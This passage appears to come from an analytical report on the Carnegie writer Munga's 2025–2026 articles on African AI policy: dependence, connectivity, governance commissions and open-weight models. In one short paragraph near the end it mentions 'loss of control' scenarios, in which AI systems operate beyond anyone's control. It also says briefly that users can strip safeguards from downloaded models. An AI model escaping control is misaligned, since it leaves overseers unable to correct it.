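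Munga also spoke about AI at public events that summer. The Carnegie Endowment's newsletter *What's Next for Africa's AI Future?* (2025) reports that she moderated a panel at the Deep Learning Indaba, an African machine learning conference in Kigali. Its short account of the panel mentions her findings on national AI strategies but not the safety report.

### Dependence and connectivity in early 2026

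Ten days after the report's second edition came out, Lakshmee Sharma, a technology analyst at Carnegie, and Munga argued in *South-South AI Collaboration* (2026) that governments in the Global South increasingly see AI as a practical tool rather than a frontier technology. The article doesn't mention the new edition.

The main danger it discusses is dependence on foreign cloud services and AI models. A dependent country may pay more, suffer when a supplier cuts it off, and end up with systems that handle its languages badly. Sharma and Munga accept that some dependence is inevitable. They want countries of the Global South to share computing power and data, as South Africa already does by opening its national supercomputing centre to researchers across southern Africa. They also suggest that regulators from these countries jointly test risk-based rules in controlled trials.

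Sharma and Munga are more hopeful than the 2025 report about closing the AI divide, partly because they count more things as success. The report's measure was based on significant models, whereas they praise InkubaLM, a small South African model for tasks such as translation in Swahili, Hausa, Zulu and other African languages. InkubaLM would barely count by the report's measure, though it could be useful to a clinic or a school. They concede that the performance and commercial prospects of regional models are still uncertain.

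Munga came closest to giving a view on frontier risk in April, when she wrote in *Africa's Digital Infrastructure Imperative* (2026) that connectivity "must not be deprioritized" as international policy discussions shift towards AI and frontier risks. She is concerned that bodies such as the World Bank have limited attention and will give less of it to getting people online, but she doesn't claim that people exaggerate the risks. Only 36% of Africans use the internet, although more than 80% live within reach of a broadband signal. She attributes the gap mainly to a lack of skills and the cost of phones and data.

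Her evidence for African priorities comes largely from Carnegie's tracker of 1,034 laws, policies and regulations, 90% of which concern digital infrastructure. The tracker is good evidence of what African governments have worked on but a weaker guide to which risks should worry them, because its documents go back to 1971 and governments had decades to write telecoms rules before anyone needed rules for advanced AI. Cybersecurity and data protection were among the ten most common infrastructure topics in 2021–2025, so governments have not ignored digital risks.

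A biographical note at the end of the brief repeats the Carnegie Endowment's description of her as "foregrounding African priorities". The brief shows what she thinks some of those priorities are, but not whether she raised them with the report's writers.

### The July 2026 article

Munga (2026) mentions the report a second time in *Another Commission for Global AI Governance. How Can It Deliver for Africa?*, an article about the AI for Good Global Commission. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) launched the commission in July 2026. Its forty members come from governments, companies and international organisations, and Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, co-chairs it. Munga asks what the commission can add when several UN bodies already work on AI.

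Munga cites the Broadband Commission, the new commission's predecessor, as a warning because it made more than seventy policy recommendations over fifteen years but missed its target of getting everyone online. She wants the new commission to produce practical results and sets out five issues that matter for Africa.

The first is the AI divide. Africa has less than 1% of the world's data centre capacity, and only 5% of its AI specialists can get the computing power they need. Participants in the Kigali dialogue put Africa's share of the world's AI talent at 3%. If both figures are based on the same definition of talent, about 15 in every 10,000 AI specialists worldwide work in Africa with enough computing power. Munga also points to basic gaps in connectivity and electricity. The World Bank estimates that only 53% of people in Sub-Saharan Africa have access to electricity.

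Her second issue is money. The Kigali summit's declaration proposed a $60 billion Africa AI Fund, which she reports had yet to get under way. The African Development Bank puts the continent's annual shortfall in infrastructure finance at $68 billion to $100 billion, so even the whole fund would not cover the shortfall for one year. Munga hopes the companies on the commission can help raise private investment.

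The third issue is governance. She argues that advanced AI requires new regulations and standards, and coordination between countries and with companies. She writes that African governments are starting to see the need for binding laws as well as strategies, and gives Nigeria's planned AI law as an example. Ten months earlier, she and Quansah had found mainly "soft law", such as strategies and policies.

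The fourth issue, which she calls urgent, is developing useful applications, especially for agriculture, health, education and climate change. She thinks young Africans should build them because the continent's economies can't give formal jobs to all the talent they produce. She points to Ethiopia's 5 Million Coders Initiative as a way to teach the skills, and links youth unemployment to the "Gen Z" protests in several countries.

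Risks and harms come last. She writes that AI risks are "increasingly documented", and cites the International AI Safety Report together with the preliminary report of the UN scientific panel. She doesn't say which edition of the safety report she means, or which risks come from which document. She then names several:

- disruption of labour markets
- AI that advances faster than anyone can measure or govern it
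- the concentration of AI development in a handful of countries
- dependence on models that exclude African languages and realities

She also says that the exploitation of data annotators and other AI workers is rising, as are state surveillance to track down government critics and cybersecurity incidents involving AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. She gives figures for the AI divide but no figures or named cases for these harms.

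### Agreement and disagreement with the 2025 report

Much of Munga's list matches the 2025 report, which also covered job losses, data workers, neglected languages and the concentration of AI development. She was writing after both editions had come out, but her point about concentration fits the first better, because the second dropped the section on the divide.

Munga goes further on surveillance than the 2025 report, whose limited scope would exclude a government that tracked critics by tapping their phones. She writes only of "technology" in this context, so her concern may extend well beyond AI. However, she doesn't mention biological or chemical weapons, which have a whole section in the report.

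The larger difference is in emphasis. Four of her five issues are about building, paying for, governing or using AI in Africa, while the report examined what could go wrong with AI and how to prevent it. In a hypothetical rural clinic with no electricity, a diagnostic tool does no harm because nobody can switch it on, so the clinic falls mostly outside a review of AI risks. For Munga, the unusable tool is a central problem because patients there go without a service that people elsewhere receive.

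But Munga warns that wider use of AI may reproduce the concentration it was supposed to reduce, because it relies on the same firms and infrastructure. If a ministry put a foreign company's chatbot in every school, for instance, more children would have access to AI, but the school system would depend on that company's prices and decisions. This is a problem for her own programme, because more data centres and applications will not make Africa less dependent if the same few companies supply them all.

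Munga asks the new commission to work out practical responses to the risks described in the UN panel's annual report. The panel may not prescribe policy, so another body has to. The AI safety report has the same limit, but she doesn't suggest that the commission use it this way. This is probably because the General Assembly resolution that created the UN panel encourages UN agencies, including the ITU, to draw on the panel's work.

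### Who sets the rules

Munga's articles on foreign partnerships raise the question of whose standards African countries would follow. Munga (2026) proposed a non-binding agreement between the United States and Kenya in *A Kenya Technology Prosperity Deal Could Help Washington Secure Durable AI Partnerships*, published in June. The US had signed four such deals, with the UK, Japan, South Korea and Sweden. Their purposes include aligning technology standards and increasing exports of American AI.

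Her draft framework has seven parts. One would harmonise the two countries' AI policies and industry standards, but none is devoted to safety. She calls digital sovereignty a "central tension" in such deals and wants these agreements to build local skills without creating new dependencies or locking a country into one supplier's technology.

Participants in Kigali asked the African Union to set regional standards, but the proposed deal could bring Kenya closer to American standards before any African ones existed. Munga replies in part that each deal can be negotiated to fit the partner's priorities. That depends on Kenya having enough bargaining power to refuse terms it dislikes, and the US would be much stronger in the negotiations.

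By November she was writing about the choices of individual developers. In *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa*, Munga (2026) argues that the United States is racing to build the most advanced AI while neglecting a second race to get its models used around the world. Many African developers have turned to Chinese open-weight models, which they can modify and run without paying for each use. The developer of Sunflower, a Ugandan language model, built it on Alibaba's Qwen 3 but used Google's Gemma for newer work, partly because Gemma needs less computing power and can run on a phone. Munga concludes that such developers are choosing what suits them rather than choosing China.

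Open weights also affect who controls the risks. A Ugandan developer can add local languages to an open model without asking permission, while the company that runs a closed model can restrict how customers adapt it. This freedom reduces African dependence on foreign companies, but it also makes misuse harder to stop. The 2025 report noted that a company cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded, and that users can remove its safeguards.

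### Loss of control and catastrophic risk

The 2025 report covers "loss of control", scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. It notes that experts disagree widely about how likely this is. Munga gives no view on that likelihood, or on whether AI could cause a global catastrophe, in her five articles from September 2025 to July 2026, two of them co-authored. She mentions frontier risks and AI outpacing efforts to govern it, but only in general terms.

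Her silence is weak evidence of what she thinks, because these articles are about African policy, and a writer can take a danger seriously without raising it in a piece on broadband or trade. She may have said more on Substack, LinkedIn or X, where her Just Security author page lists accounts. Given the report's disclaimer, her position on the advisory list doesn't show what she thinks either.
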